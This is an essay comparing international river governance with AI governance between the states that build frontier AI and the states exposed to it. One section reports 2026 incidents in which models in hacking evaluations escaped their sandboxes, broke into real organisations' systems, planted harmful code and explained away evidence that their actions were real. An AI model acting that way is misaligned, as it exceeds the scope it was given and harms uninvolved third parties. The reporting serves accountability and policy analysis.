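# What Shared Rivers Can Teach About Governing AI Between the States That Build It and the States That Absorb Its Effects

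## What makes one state "upstream" of another, in a river and in AI?

A shared river runs through two or more states, or along the border between them, and these are called its riparian states. One riparian state is upstream of another when water flows from its territory into the other's, so that its dams, canals, farms and factories change the water the neighbour receives. Governments have bargained over this relation for well over a century, leaving a long record of treaties, disputes and river measurements for political scientists, economists and lawyers to study.

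Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, puts states in a relation that looks similar. Companies in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build the models. People almost everywhere else use them or live with their effects, and their governments have little say in how the companies work. The comparison with rivers is a proposal, not an established research programme, and several features of AI have no counterpart on a river.

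### What the upstream state controls

An upstream state can reduce the flow across the border by taking water for irrigation or its cities. It can also change when the water arrives. A dam may barely change the yearly total and still ruin a harvest downstream if its operators hold water back through the summer and release it in winter to generate electricity. A sudden release can flood towns. Sewage, salt from irrigated fields and industrial chemicals also flow downstream and lower the water's quality. *A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality* (2019) treats pollution and floods as the two major harms that pass down a river.

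The downstream state can do little in return through the river, because water does not run uphill. It can flood land above the border by building a dam just below it, or it can stop ships or migrating fish. Otherwise it has to seek leverage elsewhere, in trade, money, courts or arms.

*The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (2026) captures this asymmetry in a simple model. The states stand in a line from source to mouth, and each has an inflow, the water that joins the river on its territory: e₁ for the first state, e₂ for the second, and so on. Any division must allocate all the water, and the first k states together can get no more than e₁ + … + eₖ, since water can't reach them from downstream. Under the model's no-transfer rule, each state uses its own inflow and ignores the consequences downstream. Under the full-transfer rule, all the water goes to the last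 state. In a family of compromises between these extremes, each state keeps a fixed fraction γ of the water available to it, both its own inflow and what arrives from upstream, and passes on the rest.

Suppose three states along a river have inflows of 60, 40 and 0. With no transfer, each keeps its own inflow, so the state at the mouth gets nothing. With γ at one half, the first state keeps 30 and passes on 30. The second then has 70, keeps 35 and passes on 35 to the third. The third state's whole supply depends on γ, and the states upstream are in a position to choose it.

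Egypt is close to that third state. It adds no water to the Nile and relies completely on inflow from the countries above it, according to the United Nations water data in *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (2024). Yet according to the same paper, agreements from 1929 and 1959 require upstream states such as Kenya, Tanzania and South Sudan to respect the water rights of Egypt and Sudan, and the upstream states call these agreements unfair. So geography decides who can harm whom through the water, but power, which scholars of hydro-hegemony study, strongly affects who gets their way.

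### Direct harm, and losses that come through prices

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. A tannery that empties its waste into a river saves money, while a city downstream, across the border, pays to clean the water. Because the tannery doesn't pay for the cleanup, it pollutes more than it would if it had to.

Economists treat losses that arrive through prices differently from losses caused by pollution. Suppose the upstream state irrigates new land and grows enough extra cotton to lower the price. Cotton growers downstream lose income even if they have as much water as before. But cotton buyers pay less, and under textbook conditions (full competition, complete markets) they gain at least as much as growers lose. So economists generally see a case for restraining the tannery, but at most a case for compensating the cotton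 growers. They call the price effect a pecuniary externality and the pollution a technological one.

The textbook conditions often fail. Workers can rarely insure themselves against their occupation disappearing, and a seller with market power can keep much of the gain as profit. The gain may also go to a different state from the one that bears the loss, which matters a good deal to the losing government even if world income doesn't fall.

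AI can harm people in another country directly or through the market. If a fraudster uses a model to imitate a relative's voice and empties a bank account in another country, the harm is direct. If a translator in that country loses clients to a cheap AI service, the loss comes through the market, and the clients gain. *Position* (2026) bases its argument for taxing AI use mostly on market harm, predicting that the income from AI will go to the rich countries that host chip and model companies and that the gap between them and everyone else will widen. Rules about shared rivers deal mainly with water that one state took, delayed or dirtied, so they should fit the bank fraud better than the translator's lost income.

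### Where companies build frontier AI, and where they run it

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count uses a list that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand, partly for citations and historical interest, so it includes many models that are not at the frontier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model in the top 200 in 2025, and put China less than six months behind the United States.

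*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test. It asks whether any developer headquartered in a country had trained a frontier model by 30 July 2026, as defined by California's Senate Bill 53, which sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in training. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below that threshold, based on estimated computing power. Most of the top models come from the United States and China.

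That test gives a usable line between two groups of states. A developer state is one whose territory hosts companies that build frontier AI and whose law can bind them. An exposed state is affected by frontier AI but does not build it. An exposed state can be rich and a heavy user of AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used a generative AI product in the period to March 2026, and 63.4% in Singapore.

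Building and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where the chips went. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. (The 90% sometimes given for the two countries together is based on 2025 data about large clusters.) Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

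The rest of the world divides further. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent at each location of six big cloud providers in October 2023. They sorted countries into three groups by the chips available there. The Compute North has chips suitable for training models, the Compute South has chips suited to running finished models, and the Compute Desert has no public AI computing at all. The OECD's *AI compute* classes an Nvidia H100 as able to train a model, an A10 as able to adjust an existing model or run it, and a T4 as able only to run it.

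The researchers counted again in 2025, with nine providers, and found AI chips at 132 cloud locations in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these countries, 24 could train models and nine could only run them. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. More than 150 countries had almost nothing.

These censuses are better evidence of which states have no compute than of which have the most, because they count locations rather than chips and leave out companies' private clusters. They therefore show the United States and China nearly level, at 26 locations and 22, although Epoch AI estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute.

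Location matters because a government can legally order a data centre on its own soil to check who is training what, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, but has far more trouble enforcing such an order abroad. Ownership complicates this, because a foreign government may have power over the company that runs the data centre. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that, in the 2025 count, American companies ran 87 of the locations, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so many countries in the Compute North host foreign firms' machines.

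### The two cases side by side

No study has tested the consequences in the right-hand column below. They are inferences from setting the two cases next to each other.

| Feature | Shared river | Frontier AI | What the difference could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of flow | One way, from state to state in sequence | Outward to all states at once, and between the developer states | Developer states can hurt each other, so they have a motive for restraint that a state at the source lacks |
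| Number of upstream states | One or several, plain from the map | Two at the frontier | A deal needs few signatures, and one refusal can empty it |
| Does one state's use leave less for others? | Yes | No for a model, yes for chips | Disputes move from dividing the resource to access and harm |
| Is position fixed? | Yes, unless borders move | No, but moving up costs a great deal | Exposed states may put money into their own models instead of into rules |
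| Measurability | Gauges record flow and pollution at the border | Harm shows up late and in scattered places | Harder to prove damage or check a promise |
| Private firms | Governments mostly build or license large dams | Companies build nearly all the models | A developer state must bind its firms before it can keep its word |
| Can the upstream state shut off the flow? | In part, until reservoirs fill | Yes for hosted models, no for published ones | Cutting access can work as a threat, and publication is irreversible |
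| What flows back | Little | Data, revenue, chips, minerals | Some exposed states hold leverage |

The first row implies that the United States and China are both upstream of countries such as Kenya and Chile. Relative to each other, though, they are more like two states on opposite banks of a border river, where each can pollute the other's water.

Economists commonly classify goods by whether one user's consumption leaves less for others and whether others can be kept from using them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this scheme to AI safety in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. River water meets the first condition, because water that one state uses on its fields is unavailable to the next. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can serve one more country without serving the others less, but it can refuse a customer, so the model resembles what economists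 call a club good. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is close to a public good. So is safety research, and Blomquist and colleagues expect free riding there, because each company or state has reason to spend too little on it and benefit from what others pay for.

Governments are spending more on their position than on any other feature. The index in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, listed 185 government-backed AI projects by June 2026. Most rely on foreign suppliers, usually American ones, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Twenty-one projects train models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, but none aims to build a frontier model. One of the larger ones, South Korea's A.X K1, trained for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Even if all 1,536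 had run at top speed throughout, the training would have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the Californian threshold. A state can move upstream in AI, which it cannot do on a river, but nearly every exposed state is a long way from doing so.

The effects of AI across borders are much harder to measure than the flow of a river. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that evidence on AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess, and that there is little systematic data on how common or severe even well-documented harms are, such as AI-written scams. Physical goods are not much easier to track. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two river gauges on either side of a border would rarely differ by a factor of six. Epoch AI reads the mismatch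 in the trade data as consistent with chip smuggling.

The same smuggling bears on whether a developer state can cut off another state's access to AI. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025 alone. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute through 2025 equals about a third of China's total. Hosted models are easier to withhold because the company controls the servers, but withholding them mostly removes benefits. A state that loses access to a model can still receive the scams and cyberattacks that people elsewhere produce with it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "interdependence sovereignty" for a government's ability to regulate what crosses its borders, including information.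 In principle, an exposed state can use this ability to block a foreign chatbot, an option that a downstream state doesn't have with a river.

Some exposed states supply things that the developer states could not easily do without. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Taiwan and the Netherlands are both exposed states by the test above. The two developer states also depend on each other. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, and China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs. Most exposed states have nothing comparable to withhold. They send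 data and subscription fees, and a small country's share of either is unlikely to change a company's plans.

### The nearest existing work

No settled literature compares shared rivers with the international politics of AI. Despite its title, Hoduski's *Digital Hydrohegemony* is about how computerised dams and water systems shift power between states that share a river. Oil has attracted more interest as a comparison. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* draws lessons from the fight for sovereign oil, and Lehdonvirta has likened the influence of countries that produce computing power to that of oil producers. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes inequality between states without a resource analogy, as a cycle in which investment in the leading AI nations and their power to set rules reinforce each other. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses human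 rights law to derive a state's duty to address threats to life abroad that arise from AI development on its territory.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, compares cross-border AI harms with vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental damage, and looks for ways to compensate people whom a foreign system has hurt. Tran uses "upstream" in a sense common in AI policy, to mean the company that supplies a base model to another firm. A Southeast Asian business building a medical chatbot on an American model, for example, has an upstream provider abroad. When the word is applied to states, the people downstream also include those who never bought or used the product. Tran proposes no particular institution, arguing that the political and economic obstacles to binding agreement are too large, and concentrates on sorting the harms by how complex they are and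 how quickly someone has to respond.

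## What do AI systems built in a few countries do to the rest?

AI affects exposed states through break-ins, lost contracts and propaganda, and also through cheap tutoring and medical advice. The quality of the evidence varies a lot. Companies have acknowledged specific break-ins, so the cause is clear, but they haven't disclosed where the victims are. For jobs, researchers know the countries and industries involved but struggle to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes employment.

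### Break-ins during safety tests

Developers test how well a model can hack before they release it. The tester builds an imaginary company's network, hides a piece of information in it and instructs the model to get it. In 2026 some of these exercises turned out to have a working connection to the internet, and models from four American companies got into real organisations' systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three organisations whose systems its model, Claude, had entered without permission, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In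 another, it put harmful code on a public software repository, where the code stayed for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company that Claude had not been targeting. Anthropic later added a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). On 18 September, Google announced that its model Gemini had entered the protected systems of three companies in May (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

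The same Israeli firm, Irregular, ran tests for all four developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one exercise used an invented company whose name matched a real web address, and that several customers' models targeted that address. Some of the developers' models therefore probably hit the same victim, so adding up the developers' announcements would not give the total number of victims, and Irregular has not published that total.

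No one has published the victims' countries either. Anthropic, Google and Irregular give neither names nor locations. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) reports that Meta did not name the company its model entered. The only publicly named victim is Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before the operator traced the activity to its own test, about a week after the escape. The only victim whose location is known is therefore in a developer state, and these incidents don't yet establish that a test harmed anyone in an exposed state. They do make it likely that one will, because programmers everywhere install code from public repositories and a model looking for a way in has no reason to limit itself to one country.

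The United Kingdom is an exposed state by the test used earlier. On 28 July, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, 19 times in all. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of finding it. An exposed state can thus set off the harm itself by running somebody else's model, which a downstream government cannot easily do with a neighbour's dam.

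Google says that Gemini caused no damage and stopped once it had established that the companies were real. It also says the behaviour was not misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something its developer did not want. Irregular says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. AISI found no harm, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

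Anthropic's first reading was similarly mild. In July it mostly blamed the test setup, because the instructions had told Claude there was no internet access. After a longer investigation it concluded that its models had tended to explain away good evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When Anthropic simulated part of the situation, the worst model, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models in roughly 30%. All the models in the original incidents ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, so an ordinary user would have been less likely to see this.

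For a government trying to protect its citizens, how the damage came to light may matter more than its size. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July account had noticed nothing until the company contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. As The Record points out, the victims never agreed to be targets, and neither Irregular nor its customers have disclosed whether they told any regulator. With nothing like a river gauge at the border, the public depends almost entirely on disclosure by the companies and testers who caused the problem. Aditya Vashistha, a computer scientist at Cornell, complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. He is writing about the rivalry in general, but the 2026 incidents are a concrete example of his complaint about testing.

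### Crime with hosted models, and who can patch

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), citing the Israeli company Gambit Security, reports that an unidentified person used Claude to find weaknesses in Mexican government networks and automate the theft of tax and voter records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private records* gives a fuller version of Gambit's findings. It describes a small group that used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine federal and state agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026.

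This is the clearest direct harm to an exposed state in the 2026 record. Gambit's evidence shows that the attackers used the models, but not how much they could have stolen without them or where they were. The tool was American and the victims were Mexican, and the thieves may have been Mexican too. When a factory upstream poisons a river, the police of the state that hosts the factory can reach the polluter. In the Mexican case, the United States had legal power over the company that made the tool, but possibly none over the people who used it.

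Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. They are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. This depends largely on who finds software flaws first and how quickly someone fixes them.

The number of newly recorded software vulnerabilities surged in 2026. The count measures discovery, so the rise alone is neither good nor bad news. Once a flaw is publicly listed, the software's maker can repair it, but criminals can also read about it. Exposed states are at risk between the time criminals learn of a flaw and the time it is repaired.

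Early access to the strongest tools has gone mainly to large companies. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, it judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it to a small group of trusted organisations. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them, all of them American. Their access also helps people elsewhere, since a phone in Nairobi receives the same security update as a phone in Boston. It does much less for software that a tax office commissioned from a local contractor ten years ago, or for a hospital with one technician and a backlog of updates. No published study measures how the delay in patching differs between developer and exposed states, so this difference in benefit is inferred from who holds the tools.

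### Work that crosses borders

Suppose a bank in Chicago replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot. The Filipino workers lose their income through the market, as the cotton growers did in the river example. The bank, its customers and the AI company gain, and they are all outside the Philippines.

Most figures on AI and jobs measure exposure, meaning that AI could do some of the tasks in a job, and are not forecasts of job losses. *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), a study for the International Labour Organization by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, estimated that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. The share was 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, largely because poorer countries have fewer desk jobs. Only 3.3% of the world's workers were in the most exposed group, and the researchers expected AI to change most exposed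 jobs rather than eliminate them.

Averages like these hide countries that specialise in work that AI does well. Cucio and Hennig (2025), in the International Monetary Fund paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, rated about a third of Philippine jobs as highly exposed to AI. They judged that AI would mostly help workers in 61% of those jobs, which left about 14% of the whole workforce at risk of displacement. The estimate relies on judgements about occupations, many based on American job descriptions, and a Filipino accountant may not do the same tasks as an American one.

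The effects on actual employment have looked milder so far. The Philippine outsourcing industry's association counted about 1.7 million workers in 2023 and 1.82 million in 2024, so the industry kept hiring for two years after ChatGPT launched. These figures rule out an early collapse, but we can't tell from them how many people the industry would have hired without AI, and models have improved greatly since. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2% of its staff. Many commentators blamed AI, but the chief executive denied it and pointed to a mismatch of skills.

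Two narrower studies provide better causal evidence. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses records from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers from all over the world. It compares freelancers whose work ChatGPT could do, such as writers, with those whose work it could not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The affected group got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less per month. The comparison suggests that ChatGPT caused the drop, because a general slump would have hit both groups. However, the study covers only one platform and the first few months after the release.

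The other study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found gains for workers who kept their jobs. It followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and the least experienced agents gained the most. Whether that is good for the Philippines depends on demand. If the number of customer problems stays the same, the company needs about 13% fewer hours of work. If lower costs bring in new customers, it may need more hours.

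None of these studies gives a national total for India or the Philippines, and the worldwide evidence is mixed as well. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early data, but they did find signs of weaker demand for young workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. A country whose young graduates start out in call centres and back offices would be affected sooner than most.

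### Influence campaigns

In experiments, chatbots have changed people's political opinions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that in experimental settings AI-generated content can be as persuasive as what people write. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate before national elections in Canada and Poland, both exposed states. Opponents of the candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate, a large effect for political persuasion. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, whereas a foreign propagandist has to get people's attention first.

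Real campaigns have mostly struggled to reach an audience. Microsoft's analysts reported in April 2024 that a Chinese group had circulated audio, probably AI-made, in which the businessman Terry Gou seemed to endorse a candidate in Taiwan's presidential election. YouTube took it down before many people heard it. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. The operators relied on mainstream news outlets in Latin America for an audience, getting some of the articles published there, in some cases apparently by paying. Later that year, OpenAI's lead investigator of such campaigns said that AI had not generally brought them more engagement.

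These accounts are good evidence that campaigns exist but weak evidence of their effect. OpenAI can see what a user typed into ChatGPT but not whether the resulting article changed a reader's mind, and it finds only the campaigns that use its own products. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no record with any developer. Views and shares are a poor measure of changed votes, so the safest reading is that AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, in more languages, and that nobody has shown it has swung an election in an exposed state.

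False information also crosses borders without a deliberate campaign. Tran recounts how ChatGPT wrongly linked an Australian mayor to a foreign bribery scandal. The mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation, but the claim went no further. Although the victim, the falsehood and the responsible company were all known, which is not usually the case with propaganda, it was unclear which country's courts and law should apply.

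### Cheaper models and what countries do with them

Falling prices are the best-documented benefit. According to the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, the price of running a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Most of that saving goes to the models' users, wherever they live. This is a market effect, like the lost call-centre contract, but here the exposed state gains.

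A university or ministry can adapt an open-weight model to a local language and keep running it whatever happens to its relations with the developer's country, which a price cut alone doesn't allow. On 22 November 2026, the day before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up this point in a brief. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel advises countries to let the problem at hand decide whether they use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. The panel considers language models feasible at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It also says that data has the highest value for reuse and currently gets the least investment.

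The panel also expects that countries can avoid many of AI's risks this way while preparing to share in its benefits. That seems too optimistic about the risks described above. A country that builds an excellent crop-disease model is still vulnerable to theft by someone using Claude, and its call centres still compete with chatbots. The country does become less dependent on a foreign supplier.

Trials in Africa give some idea of the benefits in practice. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Nigeria of a six-week after-school English programme in which pupils worked with a GPT-4 chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Pupils randomly assigned to the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher at the end than the other pupils, a large gain for six weeks. But the other pupils had no after-school lessons, so part of the gain may come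 from the extra teaching.

In Kenya, a chain of clinics gave some of its clinicians an AI assistant that checked their decisions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 patient visits across 15 clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the researchers found no clear difference in how patients recovered. OpenAI took part in the study.

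The results from the Kenyan clinics are relevant to a common complaint about imported AI. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues that cancer-detection algorithms developed with data from high-income countries still misdiagnose patients in the Global South, because the data left out darker skin and different patterns of disease. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, attributes this to companies deploying technology abroad without shared standards, even when they have no bad intentions. The essay gives no error rates, and a specialised image classifier differs from a frontier chatbot, so the results from the clinics don't refute its argument. They do suggest that a foreign model can help when local clinicians adapt it to their work and remain in charge of the decision.

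### Why nobody has a net figure

People who expect mostly good from AI's spillovers are often looking at different countries from those who expect mostly harm. Kanishka Narayan, writing as Britain's minister for AI in a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, described AI as already transforming economies and revitalising public services. Britain has the universities, hospitals and broadband to make that plausible. In a United Nations statement presenting the panel's first report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argued that benefits arrive where institutions, skills and data already exist, and that elsewhere the same technology can displace workers and widen inequality. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) treats the AI divide as a matter of who can influence the technology's development as well as who has access to it.

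An experiment in Kenya supports Gill's view on a small scale. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp. It made no difference to their results on average, but owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. If countries respond as these owners did, AI will help the stronger exposed states and may hurt the weaker ones, though a trial on individuals can't establish that for whole economies.

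AI use varies between countries as widely as skill does. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than 50% of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use limits the benefits of AI more than the harms. For example, someone using a chatbot stole Mexican taxpayers' data, whether or not those taxpayers used AI themselves.

No study yet adds up these effects for exposed states the way economists have measured the effects of dams on people downstream. Researchers can compare the districts a dam affects with nearby districts it doesn't, but a new AI model becomes available in most of the world on the same day. The places that adopt it fastest also tend to be richer and better governed, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would make AI appear responsible for advantages the heavy users already had.

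In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator accidentally created a comparison when it got ChatGPT blocked there for about a month while neighbouring countries kept access. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe before and after the block. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The study covers only one occupation over a few weeks, and the model is now very old. Estimating the net effect on a country would require similar comparisons for jobs, prices, crime and public services, and victims and companies would have to report incidents they can now keep private.

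## Do upstream states push costs onto their neighbours?

A government that counts only its own citizens' gains and losses will approve some dams, and tolerate some pollution, that it would reject if the people downstream were also its citizens. Economists call this free riding. A river crosses a border at a known point, so researchers can measure the water as it leaves a country and test whether the border makes a difference.

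### Pollution on the way out

Hilary Sigman, an economist at Rutgers University, made the first comparison of this kind in *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers* (2001). She used readings from a United Nations network of monitoring stations to compare pollution in international rivers with pollution in rivers that stay inside one country. Her measure of pollution was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste in the water. Sewage raises it nearly everywhere, and the pollution can travel far enough downstream to affect a neighbouring country.

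Sigman's results suggested that free riding may add substantially to pollution in international rivers. Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, summarise the estimate as 40% more pollution where rivers leave a country. But the estimate weakened when Sigman added country effects, which are separate constants for each country that account for its particular, unchanging characteristics, such as old sewers or a lax regulator. With these constants, the equations compare stations within the same country, rather than partly comparing border stations in one country with inland stations in another.

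The gap could shrink for two opposite reasons. Countries with many border stations may be dirtier for reasons unrelated to the border, in which case the 40% is too high. Or governments may set one pollution policy for the whole country. A small country whose rivers nearly all flow abroad would then have lax rules everywhere, and a comparison within that country would hide free riding. *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (Sigman 2002) raises the second possibility about similar equations. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. A constant for each station would be a stricter control, but it would also absorb the effect of the border, because a station's position relative to a national border doesn't change over time, as *Decentralization and Water Quality* (Lipscomb and Mobarak 2007) points out.

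The monitoring stations are another source of doubt. In Sigman's trade paper, which uses the same network, 291 stations reported this pollutant, 96 of them on rivers that cross or form a border. Those with usable data were heavily concentrated in Europe. Sigman also notes that an upstream country has reason to selectively report its cleaner water. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2014) looked for similar bias in the European Environment Agency's network between 1965 and 2005. Countries reported more from rivers with an upstream and a downstream state, but less from basins under heavy environmental pressure. Richer and more democratic countries also reported more. Beck and colleagues expect the bias to be stronger in networks that cover more varied countries with less coordination.

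Reports of AI incidents, which come mostly from the companies and testers responsible, probably have the same weakness in a worse form. A developer may report few incidents because it is careful or because it has not looked for them.

### Borders that moved and powers that changed hands

The cleanest way to avoid these problems is to find a place where a border, or the power to control pollution, changes while the river stays the same. National borders rarely change, so economists turned to states and counties inside one country.

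Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the US federal government sets standards for water pollution, but states can take over issuing and enforcing permits for polluters. A few states had done so by 1973, many followed over the next decade, and seven still had not by 1995. Sigman (2004), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, used this staggered timing to compare the same stretch of river before and after the upstream state took control. Sigman combined measurements of five common pollutants, taken at 501 monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995, into one index of water quality.

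The index was about 4% lower downstream of a state that ran its own permits. Sigman estimated the environmental cost to people downstream at $17 million a year in 1983 prices. This evidence is stronger than the international comparison because it controls for fixed differences between stations, and because the policy change happens in a different state from the station. A downstream state's own problems therefore can't easily explain the result.

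The water just above the border was not also worse, though it should have been if states that control their own permits go easy on polluters near where the river leaves. Sigman tested whether polluters had moved into the last few miles, where few stations would detect them, and found little support for that in 203 observations from paired stations. The estimate is consistent with free riding, but how it happened is less clear.

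As an example of the states' freedom, Sigman describes how Arkansas refused to apply federal discharge limits to its towns' sewage because it thought them too strict. The regional office of the federal environment agency said its only recourse was to take the programme back, which it called unrealistic. If developer states agreed on a common safety standard for frontier AI but left each government to enforce it at home, the American evidence suggests that governments would have plenty of room to go easy on a company whose failures mostly hurt foreigners. This is an inference, and the international case would probably be worse, since no agency stands above the states with even a theoretical power to step in.

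The number of counties in Brazil rose from 4,492 in 1991 to 5,562 in 2001 as old ones split, so the same stretch of river crossed more county borders. Lipscomb and Mobarak tracked water quality at 372 stations through these changes. Pollution rose by 2.1% for every kilometre closer a river came to the point where it left a county, and by 15% per kilometre in the last five kilometres. Yet rivers that crossed more counties did not become dirtier overall. Counties that split received more money from higher levels of government and roughly doubled their sanitation spending per person, which seems to have offset the extra pollution at the borders. Governments can thus harm their downstream neighbours even when having more governments has almost no effect on total pollution.

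Grant and Langpap also studied American states, with a better sample. Their monitoring sites come from a federal survey that picks places at random, so states could not choose flattering ones, although many of the yearly readings come from ordinary monitoring within five miles of those sites. Water quality was 3.5% worse near the point where a river leaves a state. Their measure of regulators' oversight of polluting firms was 38% worse there, which provides part of the explanation missing from Sigman's study. Local environmental charities, which can work on both sides of a state line, made up between 6% and 40% of the shortfall, depending on the outcome.

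The American gaps of around 4% are much smaller than the 40% between countries. The studies measure water quality differently, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the difference fits Sigman's finding that stations inside the European Union show less sign of free riding than other stations on international rivers. A common legal system seems to reduce free riding without ending it.

### Where governments build dams

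Studies of pollution depend on where monitoring stations are, but dams are easier to count. In *Damming the Commons*, Olmstead and Sigman (2015) mapped 4,594 of the world's larger dams in 381 major river basins. They divided the basins into 2,725 areas, each within one country and typically about half the size of Belgium, and tested whether an area had more dams when another country lay downstream.

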